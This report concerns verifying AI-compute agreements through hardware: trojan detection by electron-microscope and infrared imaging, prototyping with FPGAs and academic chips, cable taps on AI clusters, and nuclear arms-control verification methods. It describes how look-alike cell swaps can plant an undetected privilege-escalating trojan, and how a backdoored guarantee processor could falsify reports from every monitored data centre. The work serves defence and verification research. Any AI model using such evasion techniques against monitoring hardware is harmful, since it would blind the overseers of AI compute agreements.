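*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) tested whether inspectors could find small trojans by photographing a chip. The researchers, mainly from the Ruhr University and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy in Bochum, examined four chips made with successively finer manufacturing processes, from 90 to 28 nanometres.

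The team could not alter finished chips, so it altered the layouts. Moos, who had designed the chips during his doctorate, made ten changes at random positions in each layout. Four replaced a working cell with filler, and six replaced a working cell with a different one. His colleagues had to find the resulting differences between the chips and the layouts without knowing what or where they were.

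Researchers ground and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip and photographed the lowest layer with a scanning electron microscope. Software then compared every cell in the images with the cell that the layout specified.

| Process | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
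| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The software found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells. About one in 15 flagged cells was a real change, so an analyst could check all the flags by eye in a few days. Dust and debris affected 161 cells. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* suggests that a clean room and a microscope designed for chips would give better results.

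These numbers are encouraging for a small device but much less so for an AI accelerator. The imaged area of the 28-nanometre chip was just under one square millimetre. If imaging time grows in proportion to area, a 4-square-millimetre guarantee processor would take one microscope about six days. A large, 800-square-millimetre accelerator would take nearly three and a half years and produce about 300,000 false alarms. Leading accelerators also have much smaller features, which would make the images harder to read.

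### Cells that look alike

Moos placed his changes at random, but a real attacker would choose ones that are hard to see. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) used the same images to find out how much such an attacker could hide.

They compared cells by their vias, the vertical metal connections that appear as bright dots in the images. The similarity score for two cells is the share of their vias that line up. If 12 of 16 vias match, the score is 0.75, and a score of 1 means the patterns are identical. The researchers scored every pair of cell types with the same width but different functions.

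Five pairs scored 1 at 28 nanometres, compared with one at 40, none at 65 and one at 90. Many of the most similar pairs are logical opposites. For example, an inverter and a buffer can look the same from the back, although an inverter turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, while a buffer passes its input on unchanged.

The researchers' new software found all 40 original changes, including the three that Puschner and colleagues had missed. But it had a very high miss rate on swaps between the five identical-looking pairs. The detection rate on random changes is therefore a poor guide to how the method would perform against an informed attacker.

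Dorschel and colleagues then designed a trojan for Ibex to show what this could mean in practice. The attacker needs access to the layout file after the designers have finished it. Swapping two cells at 28 nanometres, or three at 65, makes the processor treat all software as having the highest privileges. Any program could then read protected keys or bypass secure boot. A certificate signer that passed Parfait's proof would lose its protection if the factory built it with this trojan.

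The team tested the altered design only in simulation and judged from the existing images how the cells would look. A tester could expose this trojan by running a program that attempts a forbidden operation. A trojan that stayed dormant until it received a secret signal would evade that test but need many more changed cells.

Designers can prevent these swaps at little cost by avoiding look-alike cells when they generate the layout. With an open layout, both parties could confirm that the designers had done so. Avoiding look-alike cells does not prevent changes to the doping, which Dorschel and colleagues exclude from their study. Huang calls doping changes invisible to most inspection methods, including electron microscopy. Dorschel and colleagues say some microscope techniques can reveal them, but expect these techniques to be expensive and difficult to apply to a whole chip.

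Another approach is to leave an attacker no room for extra circuits. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes an exercise in which 23 chip designers in four teams tried to harden layouts for a 7-nanometre process. Three attackers kept trying to insert trojans, and even the highly optimised layouts still had some exploitable weaknesses.

### Looking through the back of a chip

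Grinding a chip open destroys it, so a chip inspected this way cannot then be used. Huang's method, Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) inspection, works on chips already soldered to a circuit board. Silicon blocks visible light but becomes transparent to infrared at wavelengths of about 1,000 to 1,100 nanometres. Ordinary camera sensors can faintly detect light in this range with their infrared filters removed. Huang shines infrared light through the back of the chip and photographs the reflections from the metal nearest the transistors.

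The sharpest image in his 2023 paper has a resolution of about 1.13 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) per pixel, close to the limit for the light he used. A logic gate made with a 28-nanometre process is about 0.8 microns tall. The image can therefore show the number and size of memory blocks and other large components, but not individual gates that small.

The early images required careful manual focusing. By 2024, as Huang explains in *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates* on bunniestudios, he had built a machine that images a whole chip in minutes. On a 130-nanometre chip, it has a reasonable chance of counting every gate. At 22 nanometres, it can rule out extra logic only if that logic amounts to at least a couple of dozen flip-flops, which store one bit each.

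That margin could still hide a trojan. Twenty-four flip-flops can store a 24-bit pattern, which a random input would match about once in 17 million tries, so ordinary testing could easily miss a trojan triggered by that pattern.

Huang proposes combining infrared imaging with a scan chain, a test path that manufacturers build into chips to find defects. The scan chain links the chip's registers so that a tester can load known values and check whether the logic between the registers gives the right results. A malicious chip could detect the test and give correct results while it runs, but this would require extra circuits. If the test is complex enough, those circuits become large enough for the infrared camera to detect.

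The idea is sound in principle, but Huang describes the combined result as probabilistic and has not yet proved how complex the test must be. Manufacturers would also have to publish their test data, which they normally keep secret. Many also permanently disable the scan chain before selling the chip.

Infrared images provide stronger evidence about hidden memory. Memory missing from a chip's published design could store code that no software check can reach. *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* on bunniestudios explains that even the smallest memory blocks are much larger than the finest detail the camera can resolve. An inspector can count them and check the count against the source code.

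Huang designed the method for people who want to check their own devices, and he contrasts this with products whose makers put tamper protection ahead of inspection. A treaty device would need both tamper protection and inspection. A chip suitable for IRIS has an exposed, preferably polished back, which would also give an attacker with an infrared laser a clear path to the circuits. Inspectors might therefore image the chip just before sealing it in a tamper-evident enclosure, and open the enclosure only for later inspections.

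### Destroying samples or checking every chip

Sampling works well against a trojan in the mask because every chip made from that mask contains it. Inspecting one chip is enough if the inspector's method can detect the change. If the trojan uses look-alike cells, the method will miss it in every chip, so opening more chips will not help.

Substitution after manufacture poses the opposite problem. Suppose a handler replaces one chip in a batch of 1,000. Inspectors who destroy 20 random chips have only a 2 per cent chance of finding the substitute. With infrared imaging, they could check all 1,000 and would probably recognise a chip with a different design.

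| | Electron microscope | Infrared camera |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest detail | Individual cells | Large blocks; single gates only in older processes |
| Chip after inspection | Destroyed | Still usable |
| Best suited to finding | Changes shared by a whole production run | Substituted chips and large additions |
| Weakness | Look-alike cells and doping changes | Small additions and altered wiring |

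X-ray ptychography, which reconstructs a chip in three dimensions from scattered X-rays, could in principle show fine detail and leave the chip usable. But it requires a particle accelerator, and Huang puts the scanning time at about three hours for 20 cubic microns. The chip also has to travel to the accelerator and back, which gives someone another chance to swap it.

*Research Directions* suggests a cut-and-choose protocol for destructive sampling. The manufacturer delivers a batch, and the inspectors choose at random which chips to destroy. If only the inspectors have access to the remaining chips until installation, the manufacturer cannot send good chips to the laboratory and bad ones to the data centre. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, workshop notes from the blockchain community, looks for a similar procedure that does not depend on the manufacturer's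 honesty.

Each party to a treaty could choose its own samples and examine them in its own laboratory, so neither would have to trust the other's inspectors. Both would need the complete layout, including the foundry's cell library, but foundries share these libraries openly only for older processes.

Cheap chips make sampling much easier. If 5 per cent of a batch contains a detectable change, destructively inspecting 60 chips gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Sixty Baochip boards would cost about $540 at the bulk price of $899 for 100, while 60 accelerators at $30,000 each would cost $1.8 million.

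*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), an Oxford survey of threats from design to manufacture, also finds that no single countermeasure gives enough protection. It recommends several layers of defence, with the most thorough checks reserved for the chips where a successful attack would do the most damage. A guarantee processor would belong in that group, because the same backdoor could falsify reports from every data centre under the agreement.

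Ilhan and colleagues also propose neutral verification authorities and ways of sharing factory data without exposing trade secrets. A neutral authority would help smaller states without their own laboratories. Two major powers would probably insist on examining samples themselves, at least for the device that signs the reports.

### Whether openness helps attackers

An attacker can learn from a published design which circuit holds the key and which check to disrupt. For this reason, chip companies often add misleading structures to their designs, hoping to slow down anyone who tries to understand them. *Research Directions* contrasts this habit with the principle, set out by the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883, that a system should remain secure even after the enemy has obtained everything except the key.

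SIMPLE-Crypto, an association that develops open cryptographic hardware, accepts that secrecy can limit an attacker's knowledge but argues that it also prevents the public from understanding and improving the protections, and that this drawback grows as research advances. The association has put a hardware version of AES, a standard encryption method, through a public evaluation that covered its defences against side-channel attacks.

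Secrecy would protect chips even less under an AI agreement than it does in the market, because a state has laboratories that can image its chips cell by cell. The Berlin researchers broke AMD's closed Secure Processor with far fewer resources. Secrecy would mainly delay the first successful attack, and the state could then reuse its reverse engineering on every later chip of the same model.

Openness still carries a risk, because published code attracts attackers at once, while competent reviewers may take years to arrive. The parties would therefore have to pay for early reviews, and competitions are one way to recruit reviewers. The Darmstadt group behind HYDRANOS has run a chip-security contest with Intel since 2018, and according to CORDIS, it plans to demonstrate its results on open hardware so that others can check them.

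The parties could also share the design only with each other. This would hide it from criminals and third countries, but also from university researchers. Both parties would still have it, and either might cheat. Full publication looks better for a small device whose security should depend only on its keys. Even limited sharing seems unlikely for the accelerator, whose design is a valuable trade secret.

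### Doing without a shared chip

Some researchers think that rival states can avoid most of these problems by not relying on a common processor. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing taps on every data cable entering or leaving a cluster to compute hashes of everything that passes. An auditor can later demand the original data, check it against the hashes, and have a separate facility examine it without revealing it to the other side.

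Hashing suits this purpose because any two working devices produce the same hash from the same data. Each state could therefore build its own tap, and if the taps disagreed, that would reveal an error or cheating. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya proposes a system that operators could add to existing data centres, and asks specialists to point out its mistakes.

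This would remove the need to agree on one chip design, but not the need for inspection. Each side would worry that the other's tap might copy its data or transmit a hidden signal. The facility that examines the data also needs computers, and both parties would have to trust their output. An open design would be useful there too, though the parties could inspect a few machines in one guarded building far more thoroughly than they could inspect monitors spread across every data centre.

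## What FPGA prototypes and academic chips can test

Guarantee processors and data taps for AI clusters still exist mostly as proposals. A university group can start building one by loading the design into an FPGA, and later order a small chip made with an old manufacturing process for a few thousand euros. The FPGA is enough to answer some questions about a verification device, but others remain open even with the small chip.

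### From code to silicon

An FPGA contains many small lookup tables joined by programmable switches. A table can imitate an AND gate by storing the gate's output for every possible input. Engineers can load a design, find a bug, fix the code and load it again, often within a day.

The next step is tapeout, when engineers send a finished layout to a factory. A set of masks is expensive, so universities usually join a shared run, which puts many designs on the same set. Fixing a bug found after tapeout means paying for another run and waiting again. Fraunhofer IIS's *Taping-out Open-Source Hardware and the Reproducibility Gap* (2026) warns that getting from RTL to tapeout takes a lot of practical know-how, even with open-source designs to start from.

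| Stage | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the design code | 10–40 person-years for a guarantee processor | Mostly salaries |
| FPGA prototype | Hours or days per version | A reusable board |
| Small chip on an old process | Roughly 6–12 months per attempt | About €5,000–€35,000 for 4 square millimetres |
| Change to leading AI chips | 1–4 years | Probably tens of millions of euros or more |

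The estimates in the first and last rows of the time column come from Petrie and Aarne.

### A 900-gigabyte link on an FPGA

Petrie and Aarne put the bandwidth of the H100's NVLink at 900 gigabytes a second. To encrypt and inspect all of that data at a clock speed of 1 gigahertz, a guarantee processor would have to handle 900 bytes per cycle. If each encryption circuit takes in one 16-byte block per cycle, the processor would need 57 of them working in parallel.

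An FPGA might run the finished chip's circuits at 100 megahertz, taking ten seconds to do what the chip would do in one. But the prototype should still behave exactly like the chip, cycle by cycle. Engineers can feed it recorded traffic and check that it skips no data, that bursts don't overflow its buffers, and that it delays each message by the expected number of cycles. They cannot connect it to a live NVLink, which runs at a fixed speed. But the prototype would handle about 90 gigabytes a second, almost as much as the fastest current network cards, which carry 100. Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising part for outsiders to modify.

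FPGAs are also well suited to testing protocols. In the compute log described earlier, a chip sends its log ahead of the data. If the data take a while to send, the chip can keep computing and add later results to the same stream, and the log will not count that work. Petrie and Aarne propose that the log include an allowance for operations still to come. The guarantee processor would stop the stream if the chip exceeded the allowance, and would hold back incoming data until the stream ended. Researchers could use a few connected FPGAs to test whether this still works when a chip fails halfway through.

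Petrie and Aarne propose encrypting with AES-GCM, which can expose its key if a device uses the same starting value twice. Testers can cut the prototype's power thousands of times and check that it never reuses a value after restarting.

### Where the FPGA stops being a guide

An FPGA's lookup tables and switches do the same logical job as a chip's gates, but they draw current differently. *Power Side-Channel Evaluation using Multi-FPGA Systems* (2026) presents a tool that splits a processor design too big for one FPGA across several, so that researchers can measure its power leakage before the chip is made. An on-chip sensor replaces the usual oscilloscope. According to the paper, such tests do not replace measurements on the final silicon. The number of power recordings an attacker needs to recover a key does not carry over directly from the FPGA to the chip. An attack that takes a million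 recordings on the FPGA might take far fewer on the chip.

Simulating a chip before manufacture can miss leaks that appear in the finished chip. According to *RTL-PSC* (2019), the design code contains no information about the layout of the power network or about glitches, the brief false signals that occur when some gates switch later than others. *Leverage the Average* (2022) adds that a simulation can reveal a leak but cannot guarantee that there is none. Simulation is therefore useful for finding leaks while designers can still fix them cheaply, but a clean result is weak evidence of how the manufactured chip will behave.

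Fault injection has the same limitation. On an FPGA, engineers can flip a bit in the design and check whether the secure boot code detects it. This tests how the design responds to an error, but it does not show how large a voltage disturbance would have to be to cause one in the finished chip, or whether a laser could cause one.

An FPGA also differs from the chip it prototypes in its manufacturing variation, memory and package. A PUF loaded into the FPGA measures the FPGA's variation, as in the experiments by Gassend and colleagues, and a key stored in its fuses is only as safe as those fuses. No FPGA test reproduces the heat beside a 1,200-watt accelerator.

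These limits largely disappear if the finished device is itself an FPGA, because laboratories can then attack the same model that inspectors will install. Petrie and Aarne suggest running some or all of the guarantee logic on an FPGA. Auditors could read the configuration, and the FPGA's regular structure might make hidden changes easier to spot. The parties would have to accept lower speed and still trust the company that designed the FPGA.

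### What a small chip costs

Europractice, an EU-funded service that gives universities access to design tools and chip factories, handled 753 designs at 14 foundries in 2025 (Europractice, 2026). More than 600 universities and research institutes use it. Its EU funding is secured until September 2028 (imec, *Europractice 2.0 secures EU funding until September 2028*). It publishes most of its prices, and the table applies the 2026 academic rates to a chip of 4 square millimetres, the size used earlier to estimate imaging times.

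| Process | Manufacturing price for 4 mm² |
|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries 180 nm, open design kit | €4,980 (the minimum charge) |
| IHP 130 nm, open-source design | €6,000 |
| TSMC 65 nm | €14,500 |
| TSMC 28 nm | €33,500 |
| GlobalFoundries 12 nm | €100,000 |

The IHP price assumes that other customers fill enough of the run. None of the prices includes the engineers' time. According to Europractice's *2025 Run Schedules and Prices*, universities in Europe and a few neighbouring countries qualify for these rates. An American or Chinese group would therefore pay the standard rate, which is 10 per cent higher at GlobalFoundries.

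Each square millimetre costs about 30 times as much at 12 nanometres as at 180. Europractice lists two runs in 2026 for TSMC's 7-nanometre process but gives no price. Chip companies do not normally publish what a leading accelerator costs to develop, so any comparison with one is rough. At the 12-nanometre rate, a batch of samples of an 800-square-millimetre chip would cost €20 million. A company making a chip that large would buy its own masks instead of joining a shared run, and would use a newer process, but costs on this scale are why no university prototypes a full AI accelerator.

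Waiting times vary more than prices. Tiny Tapeout, an educational project that combines hundreds of very small designs on one chip, lists the dates for all its runs. Designs that went to GlobalFoundries in June 2026 should reach customers in December. A run on SkyWater's 130-nanometre process that closed in May should take eight months, and an IHP run that closed in September should take a year. *Low Cost Open Source MPW Access with IHP 130nm BiCMOS OpenPDK* (Grabinski, 2025) gives about six to eight months for IHP's manufacturing alone, so packaging and assembly account for part of the wait.

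The number of chips matters too. IHP's basic offer, as Grabinski describes it, includes 20. If all 20 keep their keys through a year of heat, researchers can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than 14 per cent of such chips would fail. If 1,000 chips all kept their keys, that limit would fall to 0.3 per cent. Tiny Tapeout's *wafer.space GF180* reports that a new service, wafer.space, sells 1,000 chips from $4,000, and that Tiny Tapeout's first chip from it works. Since each chip would cost about $4, a laboratory could also afford to destroy hundreds in attacks and inspections.

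### When Efabless closed

Much of this access is new, because Efabless, the American company that universities and hobbyists had relied on, went out of business. It had organised shared manufacturing runs on SkyWater's open 130-nanometre process. SkyWater and Efabless' *First Google-Sponsored MPW Shuttle Launched at SkyWater* describes the first run, in which designers had 40 projects manufactured for free. A commercial version followed in 2021, and Business Wire gave its starting price as $9,750, including 100 packaged chips.

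Efabless shut down in March 2025 after a funding round failed. Tiny Tapeout had sent it 135 designs in September 2024, and those chips did not ship until December 2025, nearly 15 months later, compared with under eight months for the previous run. The next run, with 369 designs, still has no delivery date, and Tiny Tapeout cancelled the one after that. Tiny Tapeout (2025) estimated that it would need about 50 times its volume to get the old price again.

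By late 2026 there were several replacements. Jeff DiCorpo, a former Efabless partner of the project, had restarted the SkyWater runs through ChipFoundry, and Tiny Tapeout was using three different foundries. Another sudden closure would therefore do less damage, though a research programme that depends on one supplier could still lose a year.

Some of the alternatives restrict who may handle the chips. German public money funded IHP's free runs in 2025, so customers could only borrow the chips, for at most two years, and only within the EU and Switzerland. In the United States, NW-AI Hub's *Upcoming CXR Shuttle* describes a 28-nanometre run with a target tapeout in November 2026. The run is open only to American organisations, and all the silicon must stay in the country (NW-AI Hub, 2026). Laboratories on both sides of an AI agreement should be able to attack a prototype built for it, and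 these rules would prevent that. Groups planning such tests would do better with a commercial run whose chips can go abroad, subject to export controls.

### A security chip from open tools

The German HEP project shows that a small consortium can take a security chip from design to manufacture with these resources. Kiyan, Weber and colleagues set out to make a prototype hardware security module using only free, open-source design tools. The team includes researchers at the Technische Universität Berlin and engineers from car-technology and data-storage companies. They wrote the design in SpinalHDL, a hardware description language, and used OpenROAD to turn it into a layout. IHP then manufactured the first chips.

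The design tools are as relevant to an AI agreement as the chip. Outsiders cannot normally check whether a commercial tool alters the design. With an open toolchain, each side could read the source code, run the tools on the published design, and compare the resulting layout with the one sent to the factory. HEP demonstrated that an open toolchain can produce a prototype security chip, but producing the chip does not show whether it would withstand attack by a state laboratory.

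Academic security chips have often lacked a suitable place to store a key. The IHP design kit that Grabinski described had 78 standard cells and a few fixed sizes of ordinary memory. In July 2025, IHP and two companies, eMemory and PUFsecurity, offered universities free use of a commercial PUF and a one-time programmable memory, which can store a key permanently. According to Design & Reuse's *IHP, eMemory and its subsidiary PUFsecurity Break Ground on Open Access* (2025), the offer covers non-commercial academic research, and the first tapeouts should be possible by the second quarter of 2026. At IHP's usual pace, chips from a June 2026 run would arrive in early 2027.

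The offer also supports DI-SIGN-HEP, a publicly funded German project to build an open security platform on the Caliptra design. IHP (2025) expects the project to add more types of memory to the open kit. Researchers could then measure a complete root of trust, including its key storage, on chips they had designed themselves. A treaty device would need a separate licence for the two companies' circuits, and the parties would have to decide whether they could trust circuits they may not be free to publish.

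### From 130 nanometres to an AI chip

The closure of Efabless was an unplanned test of which chip designs can move to another manufacturing process. Tiny Tapeout moved most of its stranded digital designs from SkyWater's process to IHP's within weeks, because the tools could translate the same code into another factory's cells. It did not move the analogue designs, whose behaviour depends on the physical properties of particular transistors. wafer.space describes a similar case in which a test chip reuses two OpenTitan circuits on the GlobalFoundries process.

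The parts of a security chip divide in much the same way.

| Question | FPGA | Chip on an old process | Does the answer hold on a newer process? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the logic match its specification? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the code is unchanged |
| Do the protocols survive failures and restarts? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How much data can it process? | Bytes per cycle | Bytes per cycle and speed | Bytes per cycle only |
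| Does power draw reveal a key? | Early warning | Yes, for that chip | A leak is a warning; a clean result means little |
| Can a fault defeat secure boot? | Response to chosen errors | Yes, for that chip | Only the logical response |
| Is the PUF stable, and the stored key safe? | No | Yes, for that design | No |
| Can the package shed the heat? | No | Only at low power | No |

A PUF that performs well at 130 nanometres therefore needs new measurements on any other process. Inspection can also become harder on a finer process because different cells can look alike, as Dorschel and colleagues found at 28 nanometres.

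The parties could avoid much of this uncertainty by leaving the device on the old process. The small core that holds the keys and the log does not need a leading-edge chip, and an older process makes its gates easier to inspect with Huang's infrared camera. Laboratory results would then apply directly to the product. The fast encryption circuits would go on a separate chip, because at 100 megahertz a chip on an old process would need 563 of the 16-byte circuits to match the H100's NVLink, which is probably too many for a small, cheap chip.

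Joining the two chips in one package is becoming easier to try. The Leibniz Association's *Open chiplet design* describes free software from IHP for placing several small chips on a shared silicon base, which IHP can manufacture. A university could use it to put a model of a guarantee processor beside a stand-in for the AI chip and look for ways to tap or alter the connection between them. A heater could reproduce some of the AI chip's heat.

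### Starting without the chipmakers

O'Gara and colleagues want researchers to test existing tamper protections on AI accelerators, but acknowledge that this may be difficult unless the chips' designers cooperate. Without that cooperation, they suggest starting with FPGAs. This seems right for protocols and logic, but FPGAs are a weaker substitute for testing tamper protection, because they do not reproduce the accelerator's heat and packaging, which matter for such tests.

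Petrie and Aarne divide flexHEG development into four projects that can partly run in parallel. They estimate that an outside group could produce a working version for $10 million to $100 million.

| Project | Estimated work | Where it can start |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2–10 person-years | Existing seals, locks and cameras |
| Guarantee processor | 12–44 person-years | Existing network cards, then a new open design |
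| Record of each chip's computations | About 24 person-years | A programmable network card, CPU or FPGA |
| Automatic checks of that record | At least 14 person-years | Mathematical models and ordinary software |

The total is between 52 and 92 person-years, or more if the last project grows. At the lower estimate, nearly half of that is for the record of computations, which researchers can prototype on programmable hardware, leaving its security for later. For example, an FPGA beside a real accelerator could receive claims about each operation, read part of the accelerator's memory, and recompute a sample of the results. The second project requires manufacturing, because Petrie and Aarne want a team to make the new processor as a chip and invite attacks on it.

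Combining the four parts is the main uncertainty. If they fit existing servers without much trouble, Petrie and Aarne expect that deployment could come within two to four years. Otherwise, deployment would have to wait for new accelerators and would depend on the companies whose help the FPGA work was meant to make unnecessary.

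## University experiments in nuclear arms control

Rival states have faced a version of this problem in nuclear arms control, where one state keeps secret objects in its own guarded buildings, another wants proof about them, and neither trusts the other's equipment. University researchers have built and tested several devices for this situation, and some of those researchers also work on PUFs and server enclosures.

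Past treaties mostly limited missiles, submarines and bombers, which inspectors can count without examining the warheads. Counting them still sometimes required a measurement. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. A future treaty might also cover warheads in storage. An inspector would then have to confirm that an object in a closed container is a real warhead, but a detailed radiation measurement would reveal its design.

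Since the early 1990s, researchers have worked on information barriers, devices that measure a warhead but display only "pass" or "fail". The warhead's owner worries that the device will leak secrets, while the inspector worries that it has a hidden switch that makes every object pass. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, report that no device had satisfied both sides after thirty years of work. A guarantee processor would face the same two objections.

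### Comparing warheads without learning their design

In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012), Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a measurement that never records the secret. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. They explain the idea with marbles. Alice wants to prove to Bob that her two bags hold the same number of marbles, without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, putting the same random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and checks them. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the totals. If each bucket held 812 marbles and each bag 37, Bob finds 849 in both, which confirms that the bags match without revealing how many marbles they held.

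The 2012 design needed a hypothetical electronic detector. Two years later, in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), the same three researchers described a version that could use detectors without electronics. A neutron beam passes through the warhead into tubes of gel, where some of the neutrons create visible bubbles. Before the inspection, the owner secretly preloads each tube with

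preload = N_max − N_ref

bubbles, where N_max is the expected count with nothing in the beam and N_ref the count behind a genuine warhead. If these are 1,200 and 500, the owner preloads 700. A genuine warhead then brings every tube to about 1,200, which the inspector could have predicted without the test.

Random variation in the totals could still reveal the secret. The variance of a neutron count equals its average, so if the preload were exactly 700 every time, the totals would vary only as much as a count of 500. An inspector who saw enough totals could work out the 500. The owner therefore creates the preload with neutrons too, and its random variation raises the variance of the total to 1,200.

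An owner might also prepare a preload that matches a fake. To prevent this, the inspector randomly decides which set of tubes goes behind which object. One of the objects is a reference warhead, perhaps taken from a deployed missile that the inspector chooses. With one reference and one fake, the owner has a 50 per cent chance that the preloads match the objects. The chance of passing all five of five rounds is about 3 per cent, in line with the 95 per cent confidence given in a talk by Glaser and Goldston (2015). Cheating also puts the owner's secrets at risk, because a mismatch leaves features of the object visible in the final counts.

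### Steel and aluminium cubes

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tested the method at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory and reported the results in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*. In place of warheads, they used arrangements of 2-inch steel and aluminium cubes under a black hood, with seven detectors behind them. They added up ten exposures for each arrangement, for an N_max of 1,191 bubbles. The table gives the probability that a genuine object would deviate from N_max by chance at least as much as the tested object did.

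| Object inspected | Probability |
|---|---|
| Same arrangement as the reference | 0.47 |
| Cubes swapped from left to right | Below 10^-16 |
| One steel cube added or removed | At most 3 × 10^-16 |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 0.013 |

The method easily caught the cruder fakes, but a rule that rejected only results below 1 per cent would have accepted the last one. Philippe and colleagues suggest a stricter test or more repetitions. Higher counts would help, because four times as many bubbles would halve the relative noise.

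The experiment used one beam energy, one viewing angle and no nuclear material. Princeton University's *PPPL and Princeton demonstrate a novel physical technique that may have applicability* (2016) lists open questions, including how to confirm that the reference warhead is genuine, how both sides could trust the preloaded detectors, and whether anyone could safely fire neutrons at a real weapon. Other groups have since tried different measurements. In 2023, *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* still described the best protocol as not fully worked out.

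### A processor too old to suspect

Kütt and Glaser kept the information barrier but built it around the MOS 6502, a processor from the 1970s, in an Apple IIe home computer. They consider it implausible that the chip's makers planted a flaw that would defeat an inspection device nobody had yet designed. The chip has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern processor, and enthusiasts have photographed it and rebuilt it transistor by transistor. The inspection program is about 4,000 bytes long, so each side could read all of it.

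Two custom circuit cards connect the computer to a standard gamma-ray detector. The computer records 262,144 gamma rays, sorts them into 12 energy bands, and compares the count M_i in each band with the count T_i from a reference object:

χ² = Σ (M_i − T_i)² / T_i.

A low score means a match. The reference in the test was a cobalt-60 source, and the fake was the same source with a little caesium-137 added. In 150 measurements of each, the two sets of scores were clearly separate. A measurement would take two to three minutes at the count rates expected in an inspection.

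The old processor leaves some reasons for suspicion. The custom cards are new, and a rigged card could pass false readings to an unaltered processor. The device must also store the reference measurement, which is secret. Factories still make the 6502, so an inspector would need evidence that a particular chip is old or unaltered. Kütt and Glaser plan to look at X-ray microscopy and ways of dating the parts. The chip's 8-micron process should make inspection easier, since a feature that size would be about seven pixels wide in Huang's sharpest infrared image, if the package let the light in.

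A 6502 processor could never inspect the traffic between AI chips, but it might be fast enough for a simple sensor. The prototype can handle at most about 20,000 pulses a second. That is more than enough for a building's power meter that takes two readings a second, but too slow for the coil that Gargiulo and Kulp clamped around a GPU's cables, even at 38,000 samples a second.

### Proof from a distance

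Both of these methods need an inspector on site. In *Virtual Proofs of Reality and their Physical Implementation* (2015), Rührmair, Martinez-Hurtado and colleagues asked what an owner could prove over an ordinary data link, with no secret keys or trusted sensors at the owner's end. Most of their schemes rely on PUFs that the verifier enrols in secret and then gives to the owner.

One experiment used a PUF on an FPGA to measure temperature. Designers usually try to stop heat from changing a PUF's responses, but this experiment relied on those changes. Responses at any two temperatures tested between 27 and 75°C differed in at least 3.1 per cent of bits, while at most 1.4 per cent of bits were unstable at a fixed temperature. The researchers tested only one such circuit, and it was a strong PUF, a type that software has often been trained to imitate.

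In another experiment, researchers proved that an object had been destroyed. They put a token containing glass beads inside a gelatine capsule that also contained beads, and recorded the token's laser pattern before and after adding the capsule. After they dissolved the capsule in water, the token's pattern differed from its original by an average of 10.9 per cent, and from the pattern of the token inside the capsule by 35 per cent.

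A third scheme shows how far apart two such tokens are, and Rührmair and colleagues mention missile tagging and weapons inspections as possible uses. If every permitted missile carried a registered tag, an inspector who found one without a tag would have found a violation without counting the rest. But the tag identifies only itself, so the missile's owner could move it to another missile unless removing it destroyed it. Proof of destruction has a similar limit. A dissolved tag would not prove that the AI chip it came from no longer works, and Rührmair and colleagues think proving the destruction of arbitrary objects is probably impossible.

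### A room with twenty mirrors

In *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments* (2023), Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues, including Glaser, Barak and Rührmair, turned a whole room into a physical unclonable function (PUF). Tobisch had also worked on the anti-tamper radio for a single server case. The room method was intended mainly for inspecting stored warheads, which make up about 70 per cent of the world's total.

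The inspector visits once to install two antennas and 20 motorised mirrors. Each challenge is a combination of positions for all 20 mirrors, each of which has 200 possible positions. The response is the strength of a radio signal after it has bounced around the room, measured at 100 frequencies between 3 and 9 gigahertz. The inspector records a secret list of challenges and responses before the room is sealed. The inspector then sends challenges remotely, perhaps every minute, and the owner must answer within a short time. Some challenges are decoys that the inspector cannot check, but the owner does not know which.

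The researchers tested this in a 6-metre-long steel container of empty 55-gallon drums. Moving one drum by about a millimetre changed the responses by more than three standard deviations of their normal variation over four weeks. Moving it 7.5 millimetres had as much effect as removing it.

They also considered how an owner might answer correctly after changing the room.

| Attack | Finding |
|---|---|
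| Record every response beforehand | At least 8^20 distinguishable challenges; at 0.4 seconds each, nearly 15 billion years |
| Build a replica of the room | Not tried; the inspector could add objects that are hard to copy, such as crumpled foil |
| Simulate the radio waves | Not tried; about 1,000 times larger than the biggest existing simulations, and needed within seconds |
| Train a neural network on recorded responses | Failed against 16 to 20 mirrors with about a million responses |

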